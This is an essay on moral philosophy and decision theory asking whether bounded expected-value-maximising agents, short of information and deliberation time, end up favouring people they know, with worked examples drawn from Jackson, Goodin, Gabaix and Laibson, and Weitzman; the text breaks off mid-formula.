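# Can expected-value maximising agents with limited information and limited deliberation be impartial?

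## What would it mean for a limited agent to be impartial?

Moral philosophers mostly use "impartiality" to mean giving everyone's good the same weight, regardless of who they are or how close they are to the person deciding. William Godwin defended an uncompromising version of it in 1793. Henry Sidgwick later wrote that one person's good matters no more than another's from what he called the point of view of the universe. The idea is central to consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge acts by their results. Most people do far more for their children and friends than for strangers, and the familiar debate is about whether morality allows this.

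A less familiar question is whether a bounded agent, one with limited evidence, memory, time or computing power, will end up favouring the people near to it even if it starts with no favourites. This agent wants things to go as well as possible for everyone, and it picks whichever act has the best expected results. Several philosophers think it will still favour those near to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) lists Frank Jackson among them, who argued in 1991 that a dedicated consequentialist does best to concentrate on a small group of people.

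### Expected value and the swap test

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability on the agent's evidence. For an act a with possible outcomes o₁ to oₙ:

EV(a) = p(o₁ | a) · v(o₁) + … + p(oₙ | a) · v(oₙ)

Here p is the agent's credence, or degree of belief, and v is its value function, which gives each outcome a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a bet with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If value is just money, the bet's expected value is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. If the chance of losing rises to two-thirds, the expected value falls to zero, so an agent that maximises expected value prefers the first bet to the second, though it may still lose €10 on the first.

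John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent acts as if it maximised some such sum if its preferences among gambles meet three conditions. The agent must be able to rank every pair of gambles consistently. No gamble may be infinitely better than another. Mixing two gambles with the same third one must not reverse their order. The first condition is the hardest to meet for an agent with little evidence, because the agent has to rank every pair.

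The formula doesn't specify whose good v measures. For the "economic man" of the textbooks, v measures his own interests. For an impartial agent, the ranking of outcomes must stay the same when the people in them, including the agent, swap places. If (8, 3) is an outcome in which the agent's welfare is 8 and a stranger's is 3, then (3, 8) must be exactly as good. A weighted sum of people's welfare meets this condition only if all the weights are equal. A function that depends only on the welfare of the worst-off person also meets it, so two impartial agents can disagree about a great deal.

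An impartial agent may treat two people very unequally, provided it would reverse the treatment if they swapped their whole situations. Godwin imagined a fire in which a rescuer can save either Archbishop Fenelon, who is about to write a book that will improve thousands of readers, or a chambermaid. He argued that the rescuer should save the archbishop. By the same reasoning, the rescuer should save the chambermaid if she were the one about to write the book. Godwin held that the rescuer should still save the archbishop if the chambermaid were the rescuer's wife or mother, and asked what magic there was in the pronoun "my".

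Bernard Gert defined impartiality differently, as a property of actions. On his account, an agent is impartial towards a group in some respect if its actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of the group benefit or suffer. So a professor can be impartial among her five children and also among the candidates for a job, while doing far more for the children. Gert's definition applies to conduct and the swap test applies to values, so an agent might pass one and fail the other. The question about bounded agents concerns this possible mismatch between values and conduct.

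Some philosophers doubt that impartiality requires ranking outcomes. John Taurek held that a lifeguard who can save either five swimmers or one should toss a coin, because that gives each of the six an equal chance. His position is hard to defend if outcomes are ranked. By the swap test, saving the one is exactly as good as saving any single member of the five. Saving all five is better than saving just one of them, since it is better for four people and worse for nobody. So saving the five is better than saving the one. Taurek avoids this conclusion by denying that different people's goods add up to an overall good, and anyone who agrees with him will have little use for expected value here.

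### Common aims and separate aims

Impartiality is easy to confuse with agent-neutrality. In Derek Parfit's terms, a moral theory is agent-neutral if it gives everyone common aims and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses the example of phoning a friend. If my reason to call is that it will make someone happy, the reason is agent-neutral, because a call that made a stranger equally happy would be just as worthwhile. If my reason is that the call will make *my* friend happy, it is agent-relative, because it refers back to me. Egoism is agent-relative even though all egoists accept the same principle, because that principle gives each of them a different aim. The rule that I must care for my family and you for yours, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* uses as its illustration,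 is also agent-relative.

An agent-neutral goal need not be impartial. "Everyone should promote the welfare of the Duke" gives all agents the same aim but fails the swap test. An impartial goal can also concern partial relationships. For example, the goal that as many children as possible have a parent who looks after them passes the test. It would require a father to neglect his own child if doing so would get two other fathers to stop neglecting theirs. A father with this goal would be indifferent to whether he or someone else does the good. That indifference is strange in a parent, but it matters a lot when several agents are trying to help the same people.

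### Three things "partial" can mean

Lange, in *The Ethics of Partiality*, defines partiality as the special concern people show, in actions and attitudes, for themselves and those with whom they have a special personal relationship. This matches ordinary usage but combines three things that a bounded agent can have separately. *Partial conduct* is giving more help or attention to some people than to others with equal claims, whatever the agent's final goals. A *partial procedure* is a decision rule that takes only some people or effects into account, which an agent adopts as a means to an impartial end. A *partial final goal* gives some people's good more weight, for its own sake, because of their relation to the agent.

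The political theorist Robert Goodin observed in *Fellow Countrymen* that hospital patients do better when each has a particular doctor than when every doctor divides their time equally among all the patients. The reason is that a doctor has to keep up with the case of every patient she treats, which leaves less time for treatment. Suppose four doctors each work 40 hours a week, they have 40 patients between them, and keeping up with one patient's case takes a doctor half an hour a week. If each doctor takes ten patients, she spends five hours keeping up with their cases and has 35 hours for treatment, or three and a half hours per patient. If each doctor treats all 40, she spends 20 hours keeping up with their cases, and each patient gets a total of two hours of treatment from the four doctors.

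The doctor's conduct is partial because she gives three and a half hours to each of ten patients and none to the other thirty. Her procedure is partial too, since she thinks only about the patients on her list. Yet all 40 patients do better than they would under equal sharing, and swapping any two of them changes nothing. A doctor who cared equally about all 40 would vote for the arrangement. Goodin calls special duties of this kind "distributed general duties" and holds that they get all their moral force from duties that everyone owes to everyone.

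Unusual days reveal more about the doctor's final goal than ordinary ones, when a colleague who cared only about her own ten patients would do the same things. Goodin imagines a patient who is admitted to the hospital but, through a clerical error, isn't put on any doctor's list. He says that all the staff physicians become responsible for such a patient. Unlike a doctor whose final goal covers only her own list, a doctor with an impartial final goal has a reason to step in, and the same reason to give up her own patient's place in the queue if a colleague's patient would gain more from it.

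However, a doctor might come to value keeping the rule for its own sake, so that she would not break it even to get three colleagues to keep it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about rule consequentialism, which tells people to follow whatever rules would do most good if widely adopted. Each person then aims to follow the rules herself, which is an agent-relative aim, even though the case for the rules was impartial.

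The doctor's case shows that partial conduct and procedures *can* serve an impartial goal, but not that they usually do. Goodin's defence works only if everyone has a competent protector with adequate resources, and he thought the world's states fall far short of this. He concluded that, as things stand, giving priority to one's compatriots is often, and perhaps usually, wrong.

### Three limits

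Herbert Simon, who coined the term "bounded rationality", wanted economists to replace their perfectly informed calculator with an agent that has only the information and computing capacity of real organisms. To understand what impartiality would mean for such an agent, it helps to divide what it lacks into three parts.

A limited agent has evidence about only part of the world, and which part depends on its situation. A doctor who has never examined a patient has little idea what treatment would do for him, however much she cares.

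Agents are also limited in how much they can think, because thinking takes time and effort even when the evidence is complete. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz offers £100 to anyone who can name the prime factors of 82,717 (181 and 457) within ten seconds. Most readers know the arithmetic needed to work them out, so they lack no evidence, but they will still fail to answer in time. Deliberation cost is the value an agent loses by spending time or other resources on gathering evidence and thinking before it acts.

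More effort does not always help, either. Christopher Cherniak pointed out that nobody could fully check even 140 independent beliefs for consistency. There are 2¹⁴⁰ ways for 140 propositions to be true or false, about 1.4 × 10⁴², and a very fast supercomputer would need some 20 billion years to go through them. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives the same figure as a number of pairs of beliefs. That must be a slip, because 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs.)

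The remaining limit is on what an agent knows about other people's needs and plans. The agent can learn about needs partly from ordinary evidence. Plans are harder to learn, because what you will do may depend on what you expect me to do. Goodin describes hundreds of people on a beach watching a swimmer drown, none of them closer or stronger than the rest. They all know what the swimmer needs. If they all dive in, they get in each other's way and more people drown, but if each leaves it to the others, nobody goes. They could all care equally about everyone and still not know which of these is about to happen.

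### Why the definition does not settle the matter

An agent with an impartial value function v is in that sense impartial, however little it knows. But its choices also depend on its credences p, which need not treat people alike. Suppose that one dose of a drug is worth 10 to anyone with a certain illness and nothing to anyone else. The agent has heard its sister cough all night, and has a credence of 0.9 that she is ill and 0.2 that a particular stranger is. Giving the dose to the sister has an expected value of 9, and giving it to the stranger has an expected value of 2, so the sister gets it. If the evidence about the two were exchanged, the stranger would get it. The agent's credences therefore fail the swap test, as any sensible credences would, even though its value function passes.

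Kinship itself does not affect the agent's choice in the example. If the agent knew more about patients abroad than about its own family, it would favour the patients abroad. So whether limited evidence leads an impartial agent to favour those near to it depends on what the agent knows and what it can do with that knowledge.

An agent's limits also affect which goals are useful for it to have. Schwarz notes that an agent can make its decisions easier by changing what it values. If it values obeying orders, copying its peers or sticking to a plan, it will often see immediately which option is best according to those values. By the same logic, an agent that cared about everyone equally might achieve more for everyone if it came to care about something narrower, though this needs a separate argument. Whether the change would be an improvement according to the agent's *original* values depends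 on how it would act on the new ones.

### How to judge a bounded agent

Suppose our doctor is alone on the ward at night when two patients get worse, and she can treat only one. Treating her own patient is worth 6. The other patient is a colleague's. Given what she knows, treating him has a one-in-four chance of being worth 14 and a three-in-four chance of being worth 2, so its expected value is 5. She could find out which by reading his file, but the delay would reduce the value of treating either patient by 3. She treats her own patient straight away. Did she choose well?

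If we judge her choice by its actual results, whether she chose well depends on what was in the file. If the colleague's patient was the one-in-four case, she got 6 when she could have got 14. Actual results matter to the patients, but judging her by them makes her rationality depend on luck.

On her evidence, treating her own patient has an expected value of 6, and treating the other patient has an expected value of 5. But if thinking took no time or effort, she should have read the file first. There was a one in four chance that it would have led her to treat the other patient, for a value of 14. Otherwise she would have treated her own, for a value of 6. Reading the file and then choosing therefore had an expected value of 8, and an agent that ignores the time and effort of thinking would read every file.

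In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed counting that cost. He used the term Type II rationality for "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Reading the file is then worth 8 − 3 = 5, which is less than 6, so the doctor was right not to read it. Leonard Savage had already worried that, to comply fully with standard theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

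Good's standard has a difficulty of its own. Working out whether to read the file also takes time, and so would working out whether to work that out. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, reply that one should stop grading single decisions and grade the program that produces them. Their bounded-optimal agent runs the program that does best, on average over the environments it may face, among all the programs its hardware can run:

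l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that run on machine M

where **E** is the set of possible environments, each with a probability, and V is the average value of the histories that the program produces in them. One of their examples is chess under tournament rules. A program that searches every line to the end would choose the right move, perhaps 10⁵⁰ times too late, and would lose on the clock. Some program that fits on the machine nonetheless has the best expected score, and that one is bounded-optimal, however inelegant it may be. They also prove a simple result for an agent that picks from a stock of decision procedures and pays a fixed cost for each unit of time, as people do when they keep a taxi waiting. Its best program is the single procedure whose quality, minus the cost of the time it takes, is highest.

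In the doctor's case, this changes whether she should stop to think. Suppose that on some nights the delay from reading the file loses only 0.5, and that calculating whether to read it loses 1 every night. A doctor who always treats her own patient first gets 6 every night. One who always reads the file gets 7.5 on the nights when the delay loses only 0.5, and 5 on the others. One who calculates first makes the right decision about the file every night, but after subtracting the loss from calculating she gets 6.5 and 5, so she never does better than the one who always reads. If the delay loses only 0.5 on fewer than 40% of nights, the best of these three programs has the doctor attend only to her own patient. Above 40%, the best one has her look at both, though her concern for the two patients is the same in either case.

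Reasoning more like an ideal agent can lead a limited agent to worse results. This is a problem for the view, held by some philosophers, that rationality is a standard set for ideal agents which real ones should approximate. On that view, the doctor who ignores her colleague's patient has a good excuse but still falls short of being rational. Yet the calculating doctor is more like an ideal reasoner than either of the other two, and below the 40% mark her patients do worse than those of the doctor who considers only her own list.

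Russell and Subramanian also place the utility function outside the agent. A designer uses it to score the results, and the agent's program need not represent it. So we can apply the swap test both to the standard used to score the doctor and to the doctor's own aims. A hospital board that counts every patient equally might get its best results from doctors who think only about the patients on their own lists. Conceivably, it might get them from doctors who care only about those patients, in which case the board would be impartial but the doctors would not.

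## Does knowing some people better make an impartial agent favour them?

The claim that ignorance narrows the range of people one can usefully help is much older than the theory of bounded rationality. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Adam Smith wrote that the happiness of the universe is God's responsibility, and that human beings, whose powers are weak and whose understanding is narrow, have the humbler job of looking after themselves, their families, their friends and their country. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that all but one person in a thousand rarely get the chance to benefit the public at large, and otherwise need only attend to the good of a few. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick held that most people lack either the power or the knowledge to do much good to more than a very small number of others, and that their benevolent impulses should therefore be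 similarly limited.

In his last step, Sidgwick moves from what people can do to what they should feel, and he had other reasons for this move. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* (2002), he thought that people who stifled their natural affections would have little left to counter their self-love. He also pointed out that we come to expect affection from those close to us, so we are hurt when it is absent. These reasons would apply just as well to people who knew everything. To see what limited knowledge contributes by itself, we need an argument that doesn't start from affection, and the best-known one is Frank Jackson's.

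### Jackson's drugs and police officers

Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, replies to the objection that consequentialism leaves no room for the special place that family and friends have in our lives. He starts with how a consequentialist should make decisions, using the example of Jill, a doctor whose patient has an unpleasant but not dangerous skin complaint. Drug A would relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

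Suppose that relief is worth 8, a cure 10 and death −1,000. Then drug A has an expected value of 8, while B and C each have an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1,000) = −495. Jill should give drug A, even though she knows that it isn't the best of the three, since one of B and C would cure the patient. She can't use a rule of doing whatever would in fact have the best results, because a guide to action must be, in Jackson's words, "present to the agent's mind".

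If Jackson is right about Jill, we can't object to an agent helping a friend just because some stranger would almost certainly have gained more from the same help. To help that stranger instead, the agent would have to know who they are and what to do for them.

Not everyone accepts that the drug case settles what Jill ought to do. G. E. Moore thought that consequentialists should maximise actual value. As a compromise, Persson (2008), in *A Consequentialist Distinction between What We Ought to Do*, proposes that we ought to *do* what maximises actual value but ought to *try* to do what maximises expected value. The disagreement matters little here, because an agent that picks the act with the best expected results will give drug A whichever view is correct.

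Jackson's rule combines a consequentialist ranking of outcomes with the agent's own probabilities. It does not require Jill to do any sums. Heydari Fard (2018) explains in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem* that Jackson thinks people can act spontaneously and still act on their beliefs, since they skip only the conscious review of those beliefs. Jill does not even need to want to maximise expected value. Her desires should rank outcomes by how good they are, and Jackson thinks a further desire to have maximised something would count the same value twice.

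Jackson then turns to crowd control at a football match. The police officers could roam the whole ground, each going wherever the need seems greatest, or each could stay in one sector. Jackson thinks they will do better with sectors, though every spectator's safety counts equally under both plans. Part of the advantage comes from coordination, because the officers don't all run to the same fight. But some of it would remain if there were only one officer. After an hour in the same stand, she knows which group has been drinking, which shouting is harmless and which gate sticks. If she had spent the hour walking around the ground, she would know a little about every stand but not enough about any to act quickly.

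Jackson concludes that family and friends make up a natural sector for most people, because we already know them well and can often tell what would help them. Jackson also wants agents to take their own characters into account, because character affects how likely a project is to succeed. Helping someone through a long illness, for instance, takes months of attention, and an agent who loses interest halfway through may do less good than one who helps somebody she is sure to keep caring about. Affection therefore matters in this argument only as a cause of good results.

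The officer's partiality has a limit. If she sees a barrier giving way in the next stand, she should leave her own sector, because she was staying there to keep as many spectators safe as possible. An impartial agent who concentrates on her friends has the same reason to leave them when she learns of something much more important elsewhere.

### Uncertainty alone costs nothing

Acts that help people we know don't have a higher expected value just because we can predict their effects better. Suppose that a gift would certainly raise a friend's welfare by 20, while it is equally likely to raise a stranger's welfare by 40 or by nothing. The expected benefit to the stranger is ½ × 40 + ½ × 0 = 20, so an agent that maximises expected value is indifferent between them. This would still be true if the possible benefits to the stranger varied much more widely, provided that their average stayed at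 20. The numbers already measure how good the outcomes are, so favouring the friend because the benefit is certain would require an extra preference for certainty, which an expected-value maximiser doesn't have.

Knowing how much someone would gain can even count against them. Suppose one person in ten has an illness, and a dose of a drug is worth 100 to anyone who is ill and nothing to anyone else. The agent can give one dose, either to its sister or to a stranger. The dose has an expected value of 10 for the stranger, whom the agent knows nothing about. The agent knows its sister well enough to be sure whether she is ill. Nine times out of ten she isn't, and the stranger gets the dose. This knowledge is still useful, because it raises the average value of the dose from 10 to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19.

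Knowledge of a person gives them a dependable advantage only if it improves what the agent does *for them*. If Jill found out which of drugs B and C was the cure, she could give her patient 10 instead of 8. Tailoring here means choosing the form of help that suits a particular recipient, and its value is fairly easy to calculate.

### What tailoring is worth

Suppose a neighbour and a stranger across town are both recovering from an operation. The agent can help one of them, with either cooked meals or lifts to the hospital. Some people would gain more from meals and some from lifts. The average benefit, across people and the two forms of help, is m.

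Let Δ be the benefit of meals minus the benefit of lifts for a particular person. Assume that Δ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation t, which measures how much people differ. If t is large, it matters a lot which form of help a person gets. Assume also that learning about Δ does not change the agent's estimate of the average of the two benefits, which stays at m.

The agent has some evidence about Δ, such as the neighbour's empty fridge or the car in her drive. Let L be the share of the variance in Δ that this evidence explains, so that L = 0 if the agent knows nothing relevant and L = 1 if it knows exactly what the person needs. The agent's best estimate of Δ, d, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of t√L. As the evidence improves, the estimates go from clustering around zero to spreading out almost as widely as the true differences.

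If d is positive the agent brings meals, and if it is negative the agent offers lifts. Since meals are expected to be worth m + d/2 and lifts m − d/2, the better-looking option has an expected value of m + |d|/2. For a normal distribution centred on zero, the average size of d, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, or about 0.8 t√L. Half of that is 0.4 t√L. Before the agent looks at its evidence, then, the expected benefit of helping the person is

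V(L) = m + t√(L/2π) ≈ m + 0.4 t√L

With m = 20 and t = 10, the formula gives these results:

| Share of the variance that the agent's evidence explains (L) | How often the agent picks the better form of help | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20.0 |
| 0.09 | 60% | 21.2 |
| 0.25 | 67% | 22.0 |
| 0.81 | 86% | 23.6 |
| 1 | 100% | 24.0 |

Suppose L is 0.81 for the neighbour and 0.09 for the stranger. Helping the neighbour is then worth about 23.6 and helping the stranger about 21.2, so an agent that cares equally about both will help the neighbour. The stranger loses out because the agent would choose the wrong form of help for him in 40% of cases, compared with 14% for the neighbour. If the agent could only offer meals, it would have no reason to prefer one to the other before looking at its evidence.

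The advantage of being well known is therefore limited. In general, the agent favours the better-known person unless the other person's average gain is higher by more than

0.4 t (√L₁ − √L₂)

where L₁ is for the better-known person and L₂ for the other. Here the threshold is about 2.4. If the stranger's average gain were 22, helping him would be worth about 23.2 and the neighbour would still get the help. If it were 23, the total would be about 24.2 and the stranger would get it. So when people differ a great deal in how much they need help, a rather small difference in need is enough to outweigh a large difference in knowledge.

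The threshold depends on how much choice the agent has. Suppose there are ten forms of help, with independent benefits, and any two differ as much as meals and lifts did. The expected benefit rises to about 29.8 for the neighbour and 23.3 for the stranger, so the stranger's average gain would have to be about 6.5 higher to make up the difference. Raising a child is closer to this case than to the choice between meals and lifts, since parents make hundreds of decisions that depend on what the child is like. Vaccinating someone is close to the opposite extreme, because there is one form of help and almost everyone needs the same dose, so knowing a patient's personality adds nothing.

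The agent can also give money and let the recipient do the tailoring. If the stranger knows his own needs and can buy either meals or lifts at the same cost, he will always choose the better one. The benefit is then about 24.0, slightly more than the 23.6 that the agent could achieve by choosing for the neighbour. Giving the neighbour money would also be worth 24.0, so the agent has no reason to favour either of them. This does not work for a small child, someone too ill to know what treatment he needs, or someone who lives where nobody sells it. Whether ignorance of strangers should make an agent favour its friends therefore depends partly on whether the strangers can make good use of money.

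Learning a little about a stranger also adds more to the expected benefit than learning a little more about someone the agent knows well, because the formula contains the square root of L. Raising L from 0 to 0.09 adds 1.2, while raising it from 0.81 to 0.9 adds only about 0.2. If the agent were going to help both people anyway, it would do better to spend a spare hour finding out about the stranger.

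### Estimates that shrink

Limited knowledge can also affect an impartial agent's choices when no tailoring is possible. An agent that knows its estimates are unreliable should move them towards what it expected beforehand, and the worse its information, the further it should move them. Statisticians call this shrinkage. For example, if an acquaintance tells you that a restaurant is the best in the country, you will probably expect it to be good, though not quite that good.

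The economists Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, use shrinkage to explain why people seem to care less about the future. Their agent is perfectly patient: a benefit next year matters exactly as much to it as the same benefit today. But it has to imagine future events in order to judge their value, and it imagines them imperfectly. An event whose true value is u produces a signal s = u + ε, where ε is random noise. Before it gets the signal, the agent expects events of this kind to have an average value of μ, with a variance of σᵤ². If both the noise and the prior are normally distributed, the agent's best estimate after the signal is

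μ + D(s − μ), where D = 1 / (1 + σ_ε²/σᵤ²)

Here σ_ε² is the variance of the noise. If there is no noise, D is 1 and the agent trusts its signal completely. As the noise increases, D falls towards 0 and the estimate moves towards μ.

Now suppose that μ is zero and that noise increases with the delay h before an event. On average, the agent will value an event worth u at only D × u. If the variance of the noise is proportional to h, then D = 1/(1 + αh), where α is the ratio of the noise variance at a delay of one period to the prior variance. With α = 0.1, an event ten periods away gets half the weight of an immediate one. Gabaix and Laibson imagine a "confused social scientist" who observes many such choices without knowing about the noise. He would estimate the discount function correctly but wrongly conclude that the agent discounts the future.

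They illustrate the drawback of this with a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Hitting it would be worth −4 and swerving early is worth −2. Most potholes are small, so before looking the driver expects −1, with a variance of 1. At that distance, the noise in what she sees has a variance of 9. D is therefore 0.1, and on average she will estimate the damage at −1 + 0.1 × (−4 + 1) = −1.3. Because −1.3 is better than −2, she drives straight on and hits the pothole. Her choice is reasonable given what she could see, but she would have swerved if she had known how bad the pothole was.

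If impatience comes from poor foresight, it should decrease when people can foresee more, and there is evidence that it does. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys chose between rewards on a computer screen. When the task was abstract, the monkeys behaved as if they discounted delayed rewards by 10% per second, but when it resembled foraging, they hardly discounted them. Gabaix and Laibson also cite evidence from the United States, where teaching older workers about the benefits of claiming Social Security later raised the share still working a year afterwards by four percentage points. This evidence doesn't show that all impatience is due to noise, and Gabaix and Laibson don't claim that it does.

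We can apply the model to people by replacing distance in time with social distance. Suppose D is 0.9 for a friend and 0.1 for a stranger, because the agent can judge the friend's needs much more accurately. Both would actually gain 30 from being helped. If μ is zero, the agent will on average estimate the friend's gain at 27 and the stranger's at 3. An observer like the confused social scientist might infer that the agent cares nine times as much about the friend, though it cares equally about both.

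The result depends heavily on the assumption that μ is zero. In the tailoring example, help was worth 20 on average. If the agent knows this, it will estimate the friend's gain at 29 and the stranger's at 21. But if both would gain only 10, the estimates will be 11 for the friend and 19 for the stranger, so the agent will favour the stranger. Gabaix and Laibson call the corresponding effect over time "anti-discounting", which happens when an event's true value lies between zero and the prior mean. The estimates average 20 across all friends and across all strangers, so shrinkage gives neither group an overall advantage.

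So the argument needs a reason to think that an agent's prior expectation of doing good is low. Gabaix and Laibson give several reasons why μ will often be near zero in their own setting. Good and bad events are both common. Many pleasant events are not worth having once we subtract what we have to give up for them. And people may judge an event against what they already expected, in which case its average value is zero by construction. Some of this may carry over to helping people. If I interfere in the life of someone I know nothing about, I could easily do as much harm as good. But I have much better grounds for expecting a benefit if I give a stranger a vaccine against a common disease, even if I know nothing else about him. An agent that expects help for strangers to achieve less on average than help for friends may well be right, but then it favours its friends because of that expectation,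 which noise does not justify.

The model also assumes that noise increases with social distance, just as it does with delay. This is plausible for what someone would like for their birthday, but less so for malaria or hunger, where the agent may have good statistics about people it will never meet and only a vague impression of how its cousin is doing.

Even with a prior mean of 20, though, knowing people well can give them an advantage as a group. Suppose an agent is looking for the person who would gain most from a single form of help. Gains vary with a standard deviation of 10, and the agent's evidence explains 81% of the variance among ten friends and 9% among a thousand strangers. On average, the highest estimated gain will be about 34 among the friends but only about 30 among the strangers, because the agent's estimates for strangers all stay close to 20. The help will therefore usually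 go to a friend, though which friend depends on who needs it, and most of the friends will get nothing. If strangers' needs varied much more than friends' needs, a stranger could easily be the more likely recipient.

### When the agent knows that the stranger would gain more

All of these effects depend on what the agent doesn't know. Michael Smith (2009), in *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, describes a case in which the agent lacks no relevant information. A man called Bloggs can give $100 either to his child or to a complete stranger. He believes the stranger would benefit slightly more from what he bought with the money than the child would, and that the consequences are otherwise identical. Bloggs gives the money to his child. Smith concludes that Bloggs, like most of us, cares more about his child than about strangers.

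Jackson's argument cannot justify what Bloggs does. Bloggs has no uncertainty about who would gain more, so he has no uncertain estimate to shrink. Tailoring doesn't justify his choice either, since he is giving money and the recipient will decide how to spend it. An agent with an impartial value function would give the $100 to the stranger.

A defender of the argument could reply that the consequences are never really identical. A child who learns that her father preferred a stranger will probably be hurt, and Mill thought that few injuries "wound more" than being let down by someone one has always relied on. If the money is worth 20 to the child and 21 to the stranger, and the child's disappointment subtracts 2, then giving to the stranger is worth only 19 overall. Such effects may well explain many real choices. But Smith's case excludes them by stipulation, and most parents would still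 favour their child if they knew she would never find out.

It seems better to concede that ordinary parental love involves more than an efficient use of local knowledge. If Jackson's argument were meant to show otherwise, the Bloggs case would refute it. But the argument can still be right about what an impartial agent with ordinary knowledge would do. On most days such an agent would, like Bloggs, choose a birthday present for its own child and not for a stranger, and an observer could not tell them apart. Cases where both agents know that the stranger would gain more distinguish them, because the impartial agent would stop favouring its child and Bloggs would not.

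Michael Smith suggests that the nearest and dearest objection instead tries to show that consequentialism is, in Derek Parfit's term, "indirectly collectively self-defeating". If many people tried to maximise value impartially, they might give up the projects that make their lives worth living, and everyone would be worse off. If that is true, an impartial agent has an impartial reason to keep some of those projects. This would make its conduct more partial than Jackson's argument alone does, for a reason unrelated to ignorance.

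### Favouritism for the wrong reason

Even if Jackson's argument supports exactly the right acts, many people would object to its explanation of *why* they are right. Someone who visits a sick friend because her visits do the most good there seems to have misunderstood friendship.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this complaint by pointing out that consequentialists can offer only "derivatively special obligations". An agent's reason to help her friend comes entirely from her duty to do as much good as possible. If she can produce x units of good for her friend or x + 1 for a stranger, with no further effects, the friendship does not count against the extra unit at all. Most of us think it should count for something. We also think we have some special reason to help a friend even when a wealthier person is better placed to help him. On Jackson's argument, we would have this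 reason only if our help added something to the wealthier person's.

Jackson has a good answer to part of this. His rule does not require the visitor to think about productivity. She can visit because she wants her friend to feel better, which is one of the outcomes a consequentialist values. She can also visit without deliberating. Her beliefs and the ranking of outcomes provide the impartial justification, whether or not she thinks about it.

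Even on that answer, she still differs from an ordinary friend, because her desires must rank a stranger's recovery and her friend's as equally good. If she learned that the stranger in the next bed would gain more from a visit, she would be ready to go to him. She could become more like an ordinary friend by training herself to put her friend first even then. The value of knowing one's friends well doesn't settle whether an impartial agent should do this.

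How serious the complaint is depends on what the argument is for. If the argument is meant to show that consequentialism agrees with common-sense morality, it fails, because common sense treats friendship as a reason in itself. In *The special obligations objection*, Chappell and Meissner (2023) defend the more modest position that utilitarians can make room for several kinds of partiality on practical grounds. They add that how partial we should ideally be is "a tricky empirical question". If we only want to know how an impartial agent with limited knowledge would behave, the "wrong" reason is part of the answer, because the agent favours the people it knows in pursuit of a final goal that does not favour them.

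### Whose beliefs does the agent act on?

Heydari Fard also criticises Jackson, but for his account of a right decision. She thinks that, by this account, a decision can be right even when the person who made it deserves blame for it. She doesn't discuss whether people should concentrate on their friends.

In one of Heydari Fard's examples, Jill's watch disappears from her desk. Six people are in the room, all strangers to her, and one is African American. Jill believes that African Americans commit 60% of the crimes in her country (a figure stipulated for the example), and concludes that this person probably took the watch. Heydari Fard argues that Jill's conclusion would satisfy Jackson's rule, because she is reasoning from her own beliefs and has an acceptable desire to find the thief. Yet Jill seems blameworthy for drawing it.

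One reply is that Jill reasons badly. Even if the 60% figure were true, it would not be the probability that this person stole the watch. To work that out, Jill would need to know, among other things, what share of the population belongs to the group and how common theft is among people who work in offices like hers. If 60% of the population belonged to the group, the figure would give her no reason to suspect him more than the others. But on Heydari Fard's reading, Jackson uses the probabilities an agent actually has, not those she *ought* to have, so to use this reply he would have to require agents' credences to fit their evidence.

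Heydari Fard's other main example is about desires. Jalisa is a good nurse who has become insensitive to other people's pain, because otherwise she could not do her job. At home, her lack of reaction hurts her new partner. Heydari Fard says that, under Jackson's theory, Jalisa must first acquire this disposition and is then to blame for having it. More generally, Heydari Fard argues that whether our desires match the consequentialist ranking depends partly on luck. Experiments on helping suggest that people are less inclined to help when they are in a hurry or when others are standing by, and that they don't notice these influences.

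Jackson could answer that a desire, in decision theory, is a ranking of outcomes and not an emotion, so Jalisa may rank her partner's suffering as a very bad outcome without showing it. Heydari Fard expects this answer and argues that such a thin notion of desire is too different from what we mean by a motive to settle whether someone's motives are good. She may be right about praise and blame, but the calculation in favour of the neighbour doesn't depend on either. It applies to any agent that ranks acts by their expected value, including one that nobody would think of blaming.

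The stolen watch raises a more serious problem for favouring people one knows, because the calculation can only be as good as the credences that go into it. Suppose the stranger's average gain is really 25. Helping him would be worth about 26.2, and the impartial agent should prefer him to the neighbour at 23.6. But if prejudice or carelessness leads the agent to believe his average gain is 20, it will value helping him at 21.2 and help the neighbour instead, losing 2.6 each time. It may go on making this mistake for a long time, because each time it helps the neighbour it learns more about what she needs but gets no new evidence about how much strangers gain from its help.

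## Does the cost of thinking narrow whom an agent considers?

In the examples so far, the agent already knew more about a neighbour than about a stranger. An agent that starts out knowing nothing about anyone must decide whom to find out about and when to stop, and each inquiry takes time it could have spent helping. This lost time can be enough to make it favour some people over others.

### When to stop looking

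The economist Martin Weitzman solved a general version of the agent's problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). An agent faces several closed boxes, each containing a reward of unknown size. Opening a box takes time or money. The agent can open the boxes one at a time, in any order, and keeps only the best reward it finds. Weitzman had in mind firms looking for a cheaper technology and workers looking for a job, but the boxes can also represent people the agent might help, and the rewards what each person would gain.

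The agent needs only one number for each box, which Weitzman calls its reservation price. This is the value z that would make the agent indifferent between opening the box and stopping, if it already had z in hand. Ignoring any delay, z is the solution to

c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

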